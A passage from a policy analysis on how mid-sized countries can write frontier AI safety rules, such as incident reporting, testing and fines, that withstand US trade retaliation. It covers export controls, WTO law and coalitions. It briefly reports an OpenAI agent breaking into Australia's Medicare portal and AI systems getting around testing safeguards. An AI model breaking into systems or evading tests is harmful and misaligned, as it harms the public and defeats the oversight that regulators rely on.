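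In November the Australian government announced a regulator that could punish developers for not reporting cybersecurity incidents "rapidly" or for refusing independent checks of their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government is also considering making it a crime for developers to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. The official review behind the plan recommended only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The laws are due from 2027.

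A law limited to models on the Australian market could miss a repeat of the Medicare portal break-in, because the agent responsible was not on sale in Australia. A law that applies to any developer doing business in Australia, and includes harm its models cause there, would cover such an incident.

### Testing, changes and withdrawal

A country can require testing before a model is sold there, but the developer can then release the model elsewhere first, as some have done with Europe. Developers mind this delay less when the market is small. A country with a small market can partly make up for this with expertise in testing. Before Anthropic released its model Fable 5 in June 2026, it let the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, test the model's safeguards, along with US officials and private testers. As far as is known, no British law required this. Developers benefit from good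 testers, so a country with a strong institute may get access that a larger country without one does not.

Testing before release would not have prevented either incident, though, because both involved models that OpenAI was running internally. To prevent such incidents, a regulator would have to see a model while the developer is still training and testing it. Few countries have a market that would make a developer agree to this.

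Once a model is on sale, its developer has reason to make a change for even a mid-sized market if it can limit the change to that market, as with a filter or a warning. Anthropic, for example, keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to detect attempts to get around the safeguards, and a government could require something similar for users in its country. But a developer would rather leave a small market than retrain the model for it.

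**Withdrawal** looks like the most drastic demand, but a government can enforce it with little help. It can forbid local companies to buy the service and order app stores to remove it. Determined users will get around the ban, and nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. But a developer that refuses to withdraw a model it runs on its own computers would still lose most of its local sales.

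The main obstacle to a ban is that the country's own users lose a tool that their foreign competitors keep. A ban also does little against an agent that attacks from abroad. If Australia had banned every OpenAI product in May, the agent could still have reached the Medicare portal in June, because the portal was on the public internet.

### Limits on training

No foreign government can stop an American company from training a model in Texas. It can threaten to close its market, but the threat is too small. Suppose a limit on training would cost a developer $2 billion a year worldwide, and the developer makes a profit of $200 million a year in Australia. It would leave Australia. Countries would need to put more than ten such markets together before obeying became the cheaper choice. (These figures are invented too, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of ten to change the result for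 one country.)

Data centres could give a country more direct leverage over AI developers. OpenAI has a partner for a planned 612-megawatt site in Sydney, and Anthropic has one for a 2.16-gigawatt site in Queensland, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). Both sites were still awaiting official approval in September 2026. Australia could attach safety conditions to the permits, including conditions on what the companies may train there. Before construction, though, a developer can choose another country. Once the site is built, the developer has billions of dollars invested in it and is easier to regulate, but future investors will notice how the government treated it.

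Limits on training therefore have to come from the US government, or at least from a state such as California. Australia couldn't impose them even if Washington dropped every tariff threat. Trade pressure matters most for the demands in the middle of the table, which a country could enforce but might decide are not worth a dispute.

### Cutting off access to models

Washington can also block foreign access to the models. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to Fable 5 or its more powerful model Mythos 5. The order applied worldwide, including to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violating it, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*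 (2026).

Anthropic said it received the letter at 5:21 p.m. It had no quick way to block only foreigners, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The order was a response to security concerns and had nothing to do with foreign regulation. Amazon had warned officials that users could get around the models' safeguards, and the administration thought Anthropic had not taken the problem seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models. Anthropic replied that the technique it had seen uncovered only minor software flaws, which other companies' models could also find. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts publicly sided with Anthropic.

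On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Anthropic described the organisations as American ones that run or defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Four days later he withdrew the controls altogether, ending an episode that had lasted 18 days. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), he said officials had re-evaluated the risk of diversion.

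The list is the most worrying part for foreign governments. Washington could require a licence for everyone and then exempt the countries it is pleased with, which is roughly how it has used tariffs since 2025. Requiring licences this way would also be much faster than a Section 301 case. S&P Global (2026) reported that the official in charge of export controls told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the June order and did not need to.

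While the order was in force, its terms would have required Anthropic to get an American licence before letting British or European officials test either model. A developer without that licence could truthfully tell the EU's AI Office that US law forbade it to comply with a demand for testing.

The legal basis is shaky, however. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had long held, in three advisory opinions still on its website, that using software over the internet is not an export. Congress is considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests it may not have that power yet. An American customer with employees in Canada sued over the order in June. A cut-off meant to punish Australia for an AI law would be even harder to defend, because the military intelligence rules Lutnick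 relied on are aimed at countries such as China and Russia.

Cutting off an ally would also hurt American companies and undermine the administration's plan to make allies rely on American AI. Within days of the June order, Hsiao (2026) reported in *US AI export crackdown on Anthropic sparks global push for sovereign AI* that other countries wanted their own AI. For these reasons, Washington is unlikely to cut off a friendly country over an incident-reporting law. But governments now have reason to plan for that possibility, which few had before June 2026.

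### Chips and data centres

Washington has clearer legal power over chips. Since 19 November 2026, the US has required a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese developers had used such data centres abroad to get around the ban on importing the chips. The rule is meant to hold back China, but it also gives US officials more licensing decisions about data centres in other countries, and they could delay those decisions for a government that annoys them.

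Refusing to sell a country chips would hurt it less at first than cutting off its access to models, because the chips it already has would keep working. It would mostly slow down new data centres. In Australia it would also hurt OpenAI and Anthropic, whose planned sites need those chips, so the administration would be punishing two American developers for a law they may not support.

Governments want the investment as well. Economists expect Australia's data-centre construction to be worth A$150 billion by 2030, according to The Straits Times. In November 2026 Trump threatened a new tax over data-centre investment. The tax would need an act of Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers from January, so companies have less reason to fear it than the refusal of a licence, which the Commerce Department can decide by itself. Still, a company undecided between two countries may avoid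 the one in a dispute with the president.

### Does dependence weaken a regulator?

A country can demand less of a developer if it needs the model more than the developer needs the country. How much the country would lose without the model depends on the next best one it could get. If a model is worth A$10 billion a year to Australia and the best substitute would provide 90 percent of that, losing the model costs A$1 billion a year. In June, good substitutes existed because Anthropic's other models and all of OpenAI's remained available. The loss would be far larger if Washington cut a country off from every American developer.

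People who defend computer networks are the most likely to notice a cut-off. Axios reported that the June shutdown had set back the cyber capabilities of US allies. Australia has told its government agencies that they don't need the most advanced models to stay protected and should first get basic measures such as software updates right, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. This advice is sensible, and a government that follows it has less to fear from a cut-off, though it is less reassuring if attackers have better models than defenders.

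Dependence on American models also strengthens the case for some rules. A hospital or bank that relies on one American model could lose access overnight, as Anthropic's customers did, so a government could reasonably require critical services to have a fallback. Such a rule would apply only to domestic organisations, not to the developer, so Washington would have little to object to. Some governments will want to go further and build their own models, but that takes years and more money than most of them have.

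So far Australia has acted confidently, even though Washington was already angry about its social media ban for under-16s and had called its user safety plans "censorship". Henry Fraser, a technology law researcher in Queensland, told Reuters (via The Straits Times) that Australian leaders either didn't expect an American backlash or had decided that voters' worries about AI mattered more.

The Medicare case also shows that a country would not be safe from American AI if it avoided using it. The agent did not get in through anything Australia had bought from OpenAI, so a country with no OpenAI customers would have been just as exposed. OpenAI would also have had much less to lose by ignoring that country's complaints.

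## How can national AI rules be written to withstand retaliation?

No wording can stop USTR from retaliating, because Section 301 lets it call almost any foreign rule unreasonable. But careful drafting can weaken Washington's arguments and reduce what American companies lose, which gives them less reason to ask the US government for help.

Japan's law on smartphone software is the best evidence that drafting matters. It applies only to Apple and Google, yet ITIF recommends it to the EU as a better model than the Digital Markets Act (DMA). ITIF likes that the law covers one industry, applies only to companies with some market power, accepts privacy and security as defences, and bases fines on revenue in Japan. But in the same paper, ITIF lists Japan among the countries with DMA-style rules, many of which it says hold back American technology.

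### Which developers should the law cover?

If a law's threshold is based on turnover or user numbers, critics can complain that legislators chose the companies first and set the threshold to fit. ITIF has some evidence that this happened with the DMA. It quotes Andreas Schwab, who led the European Parliament's work on the law, as saying that it should focus on "the top five" companies and not include a European one just to "appease the U.S." Politicians elsewhere can avoid making such statements, but that helps only if their law has a real safety purpose.

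A threshold based on the computing power used in training is easier to defend because it at least roughly measures danger. But developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing power, so a fixed threshold misses a growing number of dangerous models each year. A threshold based on capabilities, such as whether a model can carry out a cyberattack on its own, would track danger more closely, but the regulator would have to test a model to know whether the law applied.

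The compute threshold also determines how many of the developers covered are American. Nagrath counts seven Americans among the 12 developers that have probably passed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. California's law on frontier models starts at 10²⁶, and its heavier duties apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, according to the law firm ZwillGen. A country that copied both figures would probably exempt several Chinese developers, which have fewer chips and often give their models away, and its law would then apply almost only to Americans. The EU's threshold without a revenue test is safer in this respect, though it adds paperwork for some models no longer among the most capable.

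Equal treatment also depends on enforcement. A Chinese developer with no office in the country can ignore a regulator's letters, so the law would in practice bind only American developers unless the regulator had power over the local cloud companies and app stores that offer the Chinese model. Using that power would deprive local businesses of some cheap models.

### How large should the fines be?

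The White House memorandum of February 2025 objects to penalties that are disproportionate, or that move significant funds from American companies to a foreign government or its "favored domestic entities". A fine based on worldwide turnover invites the complaint that it is disproportionate, and spending the money on local AI companies would add the complaint that it favors domestic firms.

Smaller fines deter less. Suppose that a developer has $20 billion of turnover worldwide and $400 million in the country, and that disclosing an incident would cost it $20 million in lost business. If it hides the incident and someone finds out, it loses the same business and pays the fine. The table shows how likely discovery must be before hiding stops paying off. (The turnover and losses are invented.)

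| Maximum fine | Amount | Hiding stops paying off if the chance of discovery is above |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percent of worldwide turnover | $600 million | 3% |
| 10 percent of turnover in the country | $40 million | 33% |
| Fixed at $1 million | $1 million | 95% |

A fine based on local turnover, as in Japan, is a reasonable compromise if the government also gets better at finding incidents. A fixed fine of $40 million would deter this developer equally well and has the advantage of being the same for everyone. A fixed fine of $1 million would do little to deter a large developer unless the regulator can count many separate violations.

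### What should the regulator see, and whose tests should count?

The memorandum also lists foreign practices that could make an American company "jeopardize its intellectual property". The clearest example is a regulator demanding a copy of a model's weights, which would also create another place they could be stolen from. The regulator can avoid both problems by testing the model on the developer's own computers, but then the developer sees the test questions and can train its next model to pass them.

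American companies also object to repeating the same work for every government. A country can meet this objection by accepting test results from abroad, such as those of the UK's AI Security Institute or its US counterpart. This may even improve safety in a small country, which has few experts of its own. But the country would then depend on an institute it can't supervise, and a new government in London or Washington could tell that institute to test less. The country's regulator should keep the right to reject a foreign result if it explains why.

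Governments can answer the complaint that a rule is arbitrary or protects local industry by basing it on international standards, but the existing standards are general. ISO/IEC 42001, the main standard for managing AI, describes how a company should organise its risk management, but not how to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The EU also learned that a law that depends on unfinished standards is easy to delay. It is safer to let developers use a standard to show that they comply, but to make the duty apply even if no standard exists.

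### Should AI safety duties have a law of their own?

A government should legislate AI safety duties separately from its other digital rules, so that objections to those rules do not also threaten the safety duties. If one act covers model testing, online speech and payments to news publishers, American officials can attack the whole act as censorship or as a transfer of money. The safety law should also leave out subsidies and purchasing preferences for domestic AI, since most of USTR's new AI complaints in 2026 were about those.

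However, a separate law needs its own time in parliament, and its regulator may have to start without the staff and legal powers that a competition authority already has. A short law with few domestic supporters is also easier to trade away than one that publishers, shops and app developers want.

### Would World Trade Organization law protect an AI rule?

The World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on services, known as GATS, has been in force since 1995. It probably covers selling access to an AI model over the internet as a computer service, although its negotiators did not have anything like a chatbot in mind. Four parts of the agreement matter most for an AI rule.

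**National treatment** requires a country to treat foreign companies as well as its own, but only in the service sectors it has listed, which for most rich countries include computer services. A rule that is worded identically for both can still breach this duty if it changes the conditions of competition in favour of domestic companies. Australia would have an easy defence, because no Australian company competes with OpenAI in developing the most advanced models. France would find it harder to defend a threshold that happened to exempt Mistral, a French company. A separate duty, which covers nearly all services, forbids treating American companies worse than Chinese ones.

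**Domestic regulation.** In the listed sectors, a country must apply its rules reasonably, objectively and impartially, and give companies a way to have decisions reviewed. Licences and technical standards should not be more burdensome than necessary to ensure service quality. Following international standards counts in a country's favour.

**General exceptions.** A country can break these duties if it has to in order to protect human life or health, or to maintain public order, but it must not use the exception to discriminate arbitrarily or to disguise protectionism. The United States relied on this exception when Antigua and Barbuda challenged its ban on online gambling. In 2005 the WTO's appeal judges accepted that the ban served public morals, but they ruled against the United States because it had not shown that the ban applied equally to American companies taking bets on horse races.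 An AI safety rule would face the same test, so exempting a domestic developer could defeat an otherwise good defence.

**Security exceptions.** WTO rules let a country take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security, but only in listed situations, such as war or another emergency in international relations. The United States has long argued that each country can judge for itself whether the exception applies, but a WTO panel disagreed in 2019 in a case between Ukraine and Russia. An ordinary requirement to test AI models doesn't fit the listed situations well. The exception would be more useful for an urgent ban on a model that a hostile state was using in an attack.

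A well-drafted AI safety law should survive a WTO challenge, but Washington can act alone under Section 301 instead. ITIF notes that European negotiators consider such unilateral action illegal under WTO rules. They have a strong case, since a WTO panel ruled against the Section 301 tariffs on Chinese goods in 2020. But the United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which no longer has judges, and the tariffs stayed. CSIS leaves open whether countries could challenge the digital clauses in their trade agreements at the WTO. They could file a case, but Washington could block the result by appealing in the same way.

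Even a final WTO ruling in its favor may do little for a small country. In the gambling case, WTO arbitrators allowed Antigua to retaliate by up to $21 million a year, which was never likely to change American law. American importers also can't use WTO rules to overturn a tariff in US courts.

The defences still have some political value, though they wouldn't compensate an exporter for a 25 percent tariff. Under its Anti-Coercion Instrument, the EU considers whether the other side has a legitimate, internationally recognised concern, and Washington would find it harder to claim such a concern about a rule that clearly complies with WTO law. Other governments may also be readier to support a country that hasn't broken the rules itself.

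### What could a country copy from California and New York?

A government can also base its requirements on American law. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), California's SB 53, signed on 29 September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing severe risks, publish a report before releasing a new model, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. They must report incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if harm is imminent, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. From 2027, a state department must also review every year which models and developers the law should cover, which partly solves the problem of thresholds going out of date.

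When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, she complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed amendments that align it with California's SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state's Department of Financial Services can enforce it and write further rules. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

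Copying these laws would have done little to help Australia in the Medicare case. SB 53 mostly defines a critical safety incident by death, injury or catastrophic harm, so an agent that broke into a government portal without hurting anyone would probably not count. The law also lets developers decide how to test their models and gives no regulator the right to examine them. A country that wants more than transparency has to go beyond the Californian text, and doing so gives up some of the protection from retaliation that copying it provides.

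### Does Washington's campaign against state AI laws spoil this defence?

American officials could answer that they oppose these laws at home too. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, Trump told the attorney general to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The order also denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes two further steps. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's.

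After Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law, the state backed down before any court had ruled. In May 2026 the governor signed a weaker law based on notices to consumers. The old law dealt mainly with discrimination in decisions such as hiring, not with severe risks from frontier models. But in June, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning. Illinois lawmakers have passed a third frontier law, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

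Washington's opposition to state AI laws weakens the political case for copying them, but it hardly affects the strongest legal argument, which is that copied rules add little expense for American companies. According to ITIF, a Section 301 petitioner must show a credible injury to American commerce, though not a substantial one. As long as California's law stays in force, a developer that already writes an incident report for California would spend almost nothing to send a copy to Canberra.

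As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no law that overrides state AI rules. A bipartisan draft from June would have put a three-year freeze on state laws about how developers build AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The narrower FRONTIER Act, which followed on 23 July, would set national duties for large developers, including independent audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In return, it would bar states from adding new duties for developers on risk transparency, audits or incident reporting. None of the AI bills that committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

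Democrats will control both chambers from January, and Lori Trahan, a Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, proposed in November to let states keep any law that protects people better than the federal one. SB 53 would then survive wherever it is stricter. If Congress instead passed the July version of the act, foreign governments could copy its duties, which would be a better defence against US retaliation than copying a state law because the federal government would have written them. Copying would fail as a defence only if Congress overrode the state laws and replaced them with almost nothing.

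### A testing and reporting duty in two drafts

The table compares how a mid-sized country might write the same duties with little thought for American objections and how it might write them with those objections in mind.

| Clause | Exposed draft | Sturdier draft |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Companies with worldwide turnover above $10 billion and at least two million users in this country | Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and offers it or does other business in this country |
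| 2. Testing | The developer must submit each model to the National AI Laboratory 60 days before release | Before offering a model here, the developer must test it for listed severe risks and send the regulator a summary. Foreign institutes' results count unless the regulator explains in writing why they fall short |
| 3. Access | The regulator may demand weights, source code and training data at any time | In the investigation of a named model, the regulator may run tests on the developer's computers with the safeguards switched off |
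| 4. Incidents | The developer must report any harmful event or output, including disinformation, within 24 hours | The developer must report within 72 hours of learning that any of its models, on sale or not, has seriously injured someone or broken into a computer system in this country |
| 5. Penalties | Up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover, for a fund that supports national AI companies | $1 million per day of delay, up to $40 million, for the general budget. A court may suspend a model if the developer still refuses |
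| 6. Place in the law | A chapter of the Digital Platforms Act, enforced by the competition authority | A separate AI Safety Act, with its own regulator and a right of appeal |

The first draft would cover Google and Microsoft but probably not Mistral or DeepSeek, whatever their models can do. The second would cover any of the four whose models pass the computing threshold. That draft would miss a small model that is unusually good at hacking, but so would the first unless a very large company made the model.

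The sturdier draft gives up the most on testing. Public experts mostly read what the developer or a foreign institute has written, instead of examining every model themselves as they do under the exposed draft, so a careless or dishonest summary could get through. But the sturdier draft spares companies a 60-day wait that might lead them to release their models in the country late or not at all.

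Under this access clause, the regulator can't study a model in its own laboratory, but it can still run the most important test, which is what the model can do without its safeguards. A country with a trade agreement like Malaysia's could still face a complaint about access to technology, but the clause is much easier to defend than a standing demand for model weights.

The narrower clause on incident reporting would better withstand retaliation and would probably work better too. Its 72-hour limit matches New York's law, and it would cover the Medicare breach even though the agent was never on sale. If developers had to report every harmful output, a report like that would be hard to find among thousands of others, and the word "disinformation" would start an argument about free speech. The drawback of the narrower clause is that the country would not receive reports about slower harms,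 such as a chatbot's effect on children.

The draft cuts the maximum fine for a developer with $20 billion of turnover from $1.2 billion to $40 million. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's report came 26 days after a 72-hour deadline would have expired, so the fine would have been $26 million. A developer might still pay $40 million to release a profitable model without testing it, so the draft adds suspension. Suspension can cost the developer more than the fine, but the government gains no money from it, so it is harder to describe as a transfer of American wealth.

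If a law places AI safety under a different regulator from app stores, an American complaint about app stores doesn't automatically become a complaint about AI safety. But the separate regulator starts with less experience and has to build up a staff.

### What did careful wording achieve in South Korea?

South Korea kept its platform bill narrow and presented it as a matter of fairness, but CSIS found that Washington called the rules discriminatory trade barriers regardless of how South Korea framed them.

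American criticism has since shifted from the wording of the rules to the regulator that enforces them. *South Korea's Antitrust Regime Burdens American Innovators* (Nicastro, Balbontin and Kim, 2026) compared ten years of fines by the Korea Fair Trade Commission, the competition authority, and found that the average fine on an American company was 21 times the average on a Korean one. It concludes that South Korea should reconsider giving the commission more power over platforms. *US corporate discrimination in South Korea* (Choi, 2026) reports a similar charge from a Los Angeles Times column, which argues that American companies also pay more than Chinese ones.

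The ratio of 21 is weaker evidence than it looks. Fines for abusing a dominant position make up 87 percent of the American total, and without them the ratio falls to three. A few very large cases, such as the fine of about one trillion won on the chipmaker Qualcomm announced in December 2016, can greatly raise such an average. Larger companies also tend to pay larger fines for the same conduct. But changing the platform bill's wording could not answer this complaint, because it concerns what the commission has already done.

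A second law, South Korea's revised Network Act, had a similar reception. In July 2026 the US State Department expressed "significant concerns" about the act, which targets false information online (Park, 2026, *US State Department expresses 'significant concerns' over Korea's 'fake news' law*). South Korea's foreign ministry replied that nothing in the law discriminates against foreign companies (The Korea Times, 2026, *Korea says revised network act nondiscriminatory, vows continued talks with US*). Republican lawmakers still objected, and in August the Korean government had to defend the law again (Bahk, 2026, *Korea denies 'fake news' law discriminates against US tech firms*). The law's fines go up to one billion won, or about $700,000, so the money is unlikely to have been the main problem.

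Yet Washington has barely objected to the safety duties in South Korea's AI Basic Act, although the Act's rule on local representatives is openly aimed at foreign developers. Neutral wording seems to matter less than what the law covers and who runs it. The Act doesn't regulate political speech or help American companies' competitors, and it is run by the science ministry, not the competition authority. This makes clause 6 more important than it looks. Careful drafting can keep an AI safety law out of the disputes over speech and market power, but South Korea's experience gives little reason to think it would help once Washington decided to oppose the safety duties themselves.

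## Can middle powers resist US pressure together?

If Washington retaliates against a single middle power, that country can do little to hurt the United States in return. A group of middle powers could do more, but Washington could offer each member a separate deal, and each would be tempted to take it.

### Why a group is hard to hold together

Suppose that Washington has a fixed amount of retaliation, worth 10, and spreads it evenly over all the countries that adopt a certain AI safety rule. The rule is worth 2 to each of them. With n countries, each loses 10/n, so the rule pays only if

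2 > 10/n, or n > 5.

A country that acts alone loses 8 on balance, while six countries that act together gain 0.33 each. But Washington could offer one of the six a lower tariff worth 0.5 for dropping the rule, and that country would gain more by accepting. The other five would then break even. If a second country left, the remaining four would lose 0.5 each and would have to drop the rule too.

AI safety rules make leaving the group even more tempting. A developer mostly tests a model once for all markets, so a country can benefit from other countries' testing rules without having its own. If it kept 1.5 of the 2 that way, it would gain by leaving any group of fewer than 20, even without an offer from Washington.

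| Countries with the rule | Each one's loss from retaliation | Each one's net gain | Does a country gain by leaving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −8 | Yes |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| 6 | 1.67 | 0.33 | Yes |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 25 | 0.4 | 1.6 | No |

### What if Washington can hit everyone at once?

The US does not have a fixed amount of retaliation to divide among the countries that resist it. USTR's forced-labour duties, for example, cover 60 economies at once. If each country lost the same amount however many took part, a larger group would offer no protection. But these duties mostly replaced earlier tariffs, as 顾 (2026) notes in *比起美国加税，欧盟的对华新规可能更“阴”*, so they show only that Washington can keep a moderate tariff on almost everyone, which is easier than adding a heavy one.

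Heavy tariffs cost the United States more as it imposes them on more countries. If it taxes one country's goods, American importers can buy from another, but if it taxes 15 countries' goods, they have fewer alternatives. Suppose that punishing the first country costs the United States 0.5, the second 1.5, the third 2.5 and the fourth 3.5, and that each punishment is worth 3 to Washington as a warning to others. Washington would stop after three. If nobody knew which three it would choose, each of n countries would expect to lose 30/n, and keeping the rule would be worthwhile for the members of a group of more than 15.

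The three countries that Washington targeted would still lose 8 each on balance and would want to leave. A group of 20 could keep them in by sharing the total loss of 30, because each country's share would be 1.5, less than the rule is worth. They would have to agree to share the loss before Washington picked its targets, because afterwards the 17 countries it spared would be tempted not to contribute.

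A separate deal is also worth less if Washington might not keep it. Trump said the tariff he threatened in June 2026 over digital taxes would override trade agreements, whether or not they were signed or in effect, according to Xinhua's *欧盟回应特朗普关税威胁* (惠, 2026). In the six-country example, a country that saw only a 50% chance of Washington keeping the deal would value the offer of 0.5 at 0.25, and would do better to stay in the group.

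### How does the Anti-Coercion Instrument work?

The EU is the only group of middle powers with a legal procedure for joint retaliation. Its Anti-Coercion Instrument (ACI) has been in force since December 2023. The European Union regulation sets out these steps:

1. Complaint. A company, a trade union, a member state or the European Parliament can give the Commission evidence of coercion. The Commission can also start an examination by itself, and should normally finish within four months.
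2. Finding. If the Commission concludes that a foreign measure is coercion, it sends a proposal with its reasons to the Council, which represents the member states.
3. Vote. The Council decides by qualified majority, which means at least 15 of the 27 states with 65 percent of the EU's population. It should normally take no more than ten weeks.
4. Talks. The Commission asks the other country to stop and can offer negotiations, mediation or a case before an international court. It normally has up to six months to assess whether countermeasures are needed.
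5. Countermeasures. The Commission picks from a list of ten types, and a committee of national officials votes on its choice. The measures may not exceed the harm done to the EU, and normally start within three months.
6. End. The Commission suspends the measures when the other country suspends the coercion.

If the Commission used all of this time, a complaint in January 2027 would lead to countermeasures in April 2028. USTR's forced-labour cases took less than a third as long. The EU can move faster, though. It can also act when a country has only threatened a tariff, by adopting countermeasures that take effect on the same day as the tariff.

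The EU's possible countermeasures go well beyond tariffs. It can restrict services and investment, shut foreign companies out of public contracts, and limit the protection or commercial use of their intellectual property. Measures on services could hurt American AI developers badly, because they could stop European customers from using a model. Measures on intellectual property would probably hurt them less, because developers protect their best models mainly by keeping the weights secret, and the EU can't undo that by suspending intellectual property rights.

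The regulation also provides for joint action with countries outside the EU. Article 7 requires the Commission to consult or cooperate with any country that faces the same or similar coercion, which can include coordinating their responses. The EU must also consider any pattern of interference, including interference in other countries, so American threats against Canada or Brazil could strengthen a European case.

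### The Greenland tariff threats

The EU came closest to using the ACI in January 2026. On 17 January Trump announced tariffs on eight European countries that opposed an American takeover of Greenland, a self-governing part of Denmark. The tariffs were to start at 10 percent in February and rise to 25 percent in June. France wanted the EU to activate the instrument, while Germany and others preferred to talk first.

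American technology companies were the obvious target. About three quarters of the services traded between the EU and the United States can be delivered digitally, according to *How the EU’s trade ‘bazooka’ could hit the US tech sector* (2026). In that article, Dylan Geraets, a trade lawyer at Mayer Brown, said the Commission was almost certainly already assessing which sectors to target. He thought uncertainty about how far the EU would go helped deter Washington. But Dario Maisto, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, doubted that the EU could restrict business software, because so many European companies depend on Microsoft. He found restrictions on consumer services such as social media more plausible.

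Trump dropped the threat on 21 January, after talks with NATO's secretary general about a future deal on Greenland. The Commission had not started the ACI procedure. The debate about using it may have helped, but American share prices had also fallen sharply the day before, and Trump could present the NATO talks as a success. The episode is therefore weak evidence that the ACI works as a deterrent.

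Six of the eight countries were EU members, but they had only about 43 percent of the EU's population, far too little to pass a finding without other member states. Such a shortfall is typical. GTPO's *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, a November 2026 paper from a European trade think tank, examined 27 episodes of coercion against EU members since 2016. The states that were targeted or particularly exposed did not form a qualified majority in any of them, and the broadest episode involved only seven. Twelve member states do not appear in the data.

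As of November 2026, the EU had not used the instrument. Zurstrassen and Schaupp (2026) argue in *Europe needs new trade tools* that the EU already has the tool it needs against coercion and that the constraint is political. In October, after a joint proposal from France and Germany, EU leaders also asked the Commission for new trade instruments. Their main concern was China, but a faster procedure could also be used against Washington.

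GTPO proposes letting the Commission decide by itself whether coercion has occurred, while member states keep control of retaliation. Governments that fear a trade war could then let the EU call a threat coercion without voting for countermeasures. This would fix a weakness, but member states would have to give up a vote that some of them value as a way to stop a conflict early.

### Carney's speech and the Pacific trade pact

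Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney made the best-known case for joint resistance at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January, during the Greenland dispute. In his speech, published as *‘The Old Order is Not Coming Back’* (Carney, 2026), he said that middle powers "aren't powerless". He said that countries tend to hope that "compliance will buy safety", but that it won't. DW quoted him as saying that middle powers could compete with each other for favour or combine.

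The model describes this same choice. Carney had faced it when Canada dropped its digital services tax, which did not spare the country higher tariffs.

Carney's speech did not commit Canada to any specific action if Washington punished another country. His most concrete proposal was a bridge between the EU and the Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), a trade pact of 12 countries including Japan, Canada, Australia, Vietnam and the United Kingdom. He said this would create a trading bloc of 1.5 billion people, according to Asian Century Institute's *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney at Davos 2026*. The current members of the two groups have closer to one billion people in total.

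A bridge between the EU and the CPTPP could reduce a country's losses when the US closes its market, but only slowly. If Canada moved a tenth of its exports to the US elsewhere, the US share of its goods exports would still be about 65 percent. The EU already has trade agreements with most CPTPP members, so the main gain would come from details such as letting companies count parts from both blocs when qualifying for lower tariffs.

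A promise of mutual help would matter more for AI rules, but trade agreements don't normally contain one. A digital chapter could also cause trouble for Malaysia, a CPTPP member, because the country has promised to consult Washington about some digital trade deals.

### From common statements to common AI rules

In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission jointly called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). One reason given in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) is that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the leaders also wanted countries to share incident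 reports.

A group of 21 would be large enough in every version of the model except the one in which Washington retaliates equally hard against everyone. But the call doesn't require any of them to pass a law, so they have not yet done anything Washington might retaliate against.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November, at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories as six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. A list published the next day in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone, and leaves out one company, Japan's Sakana AI. According to Stanciuc's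 *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

The text mixes commitments with much weaker language:

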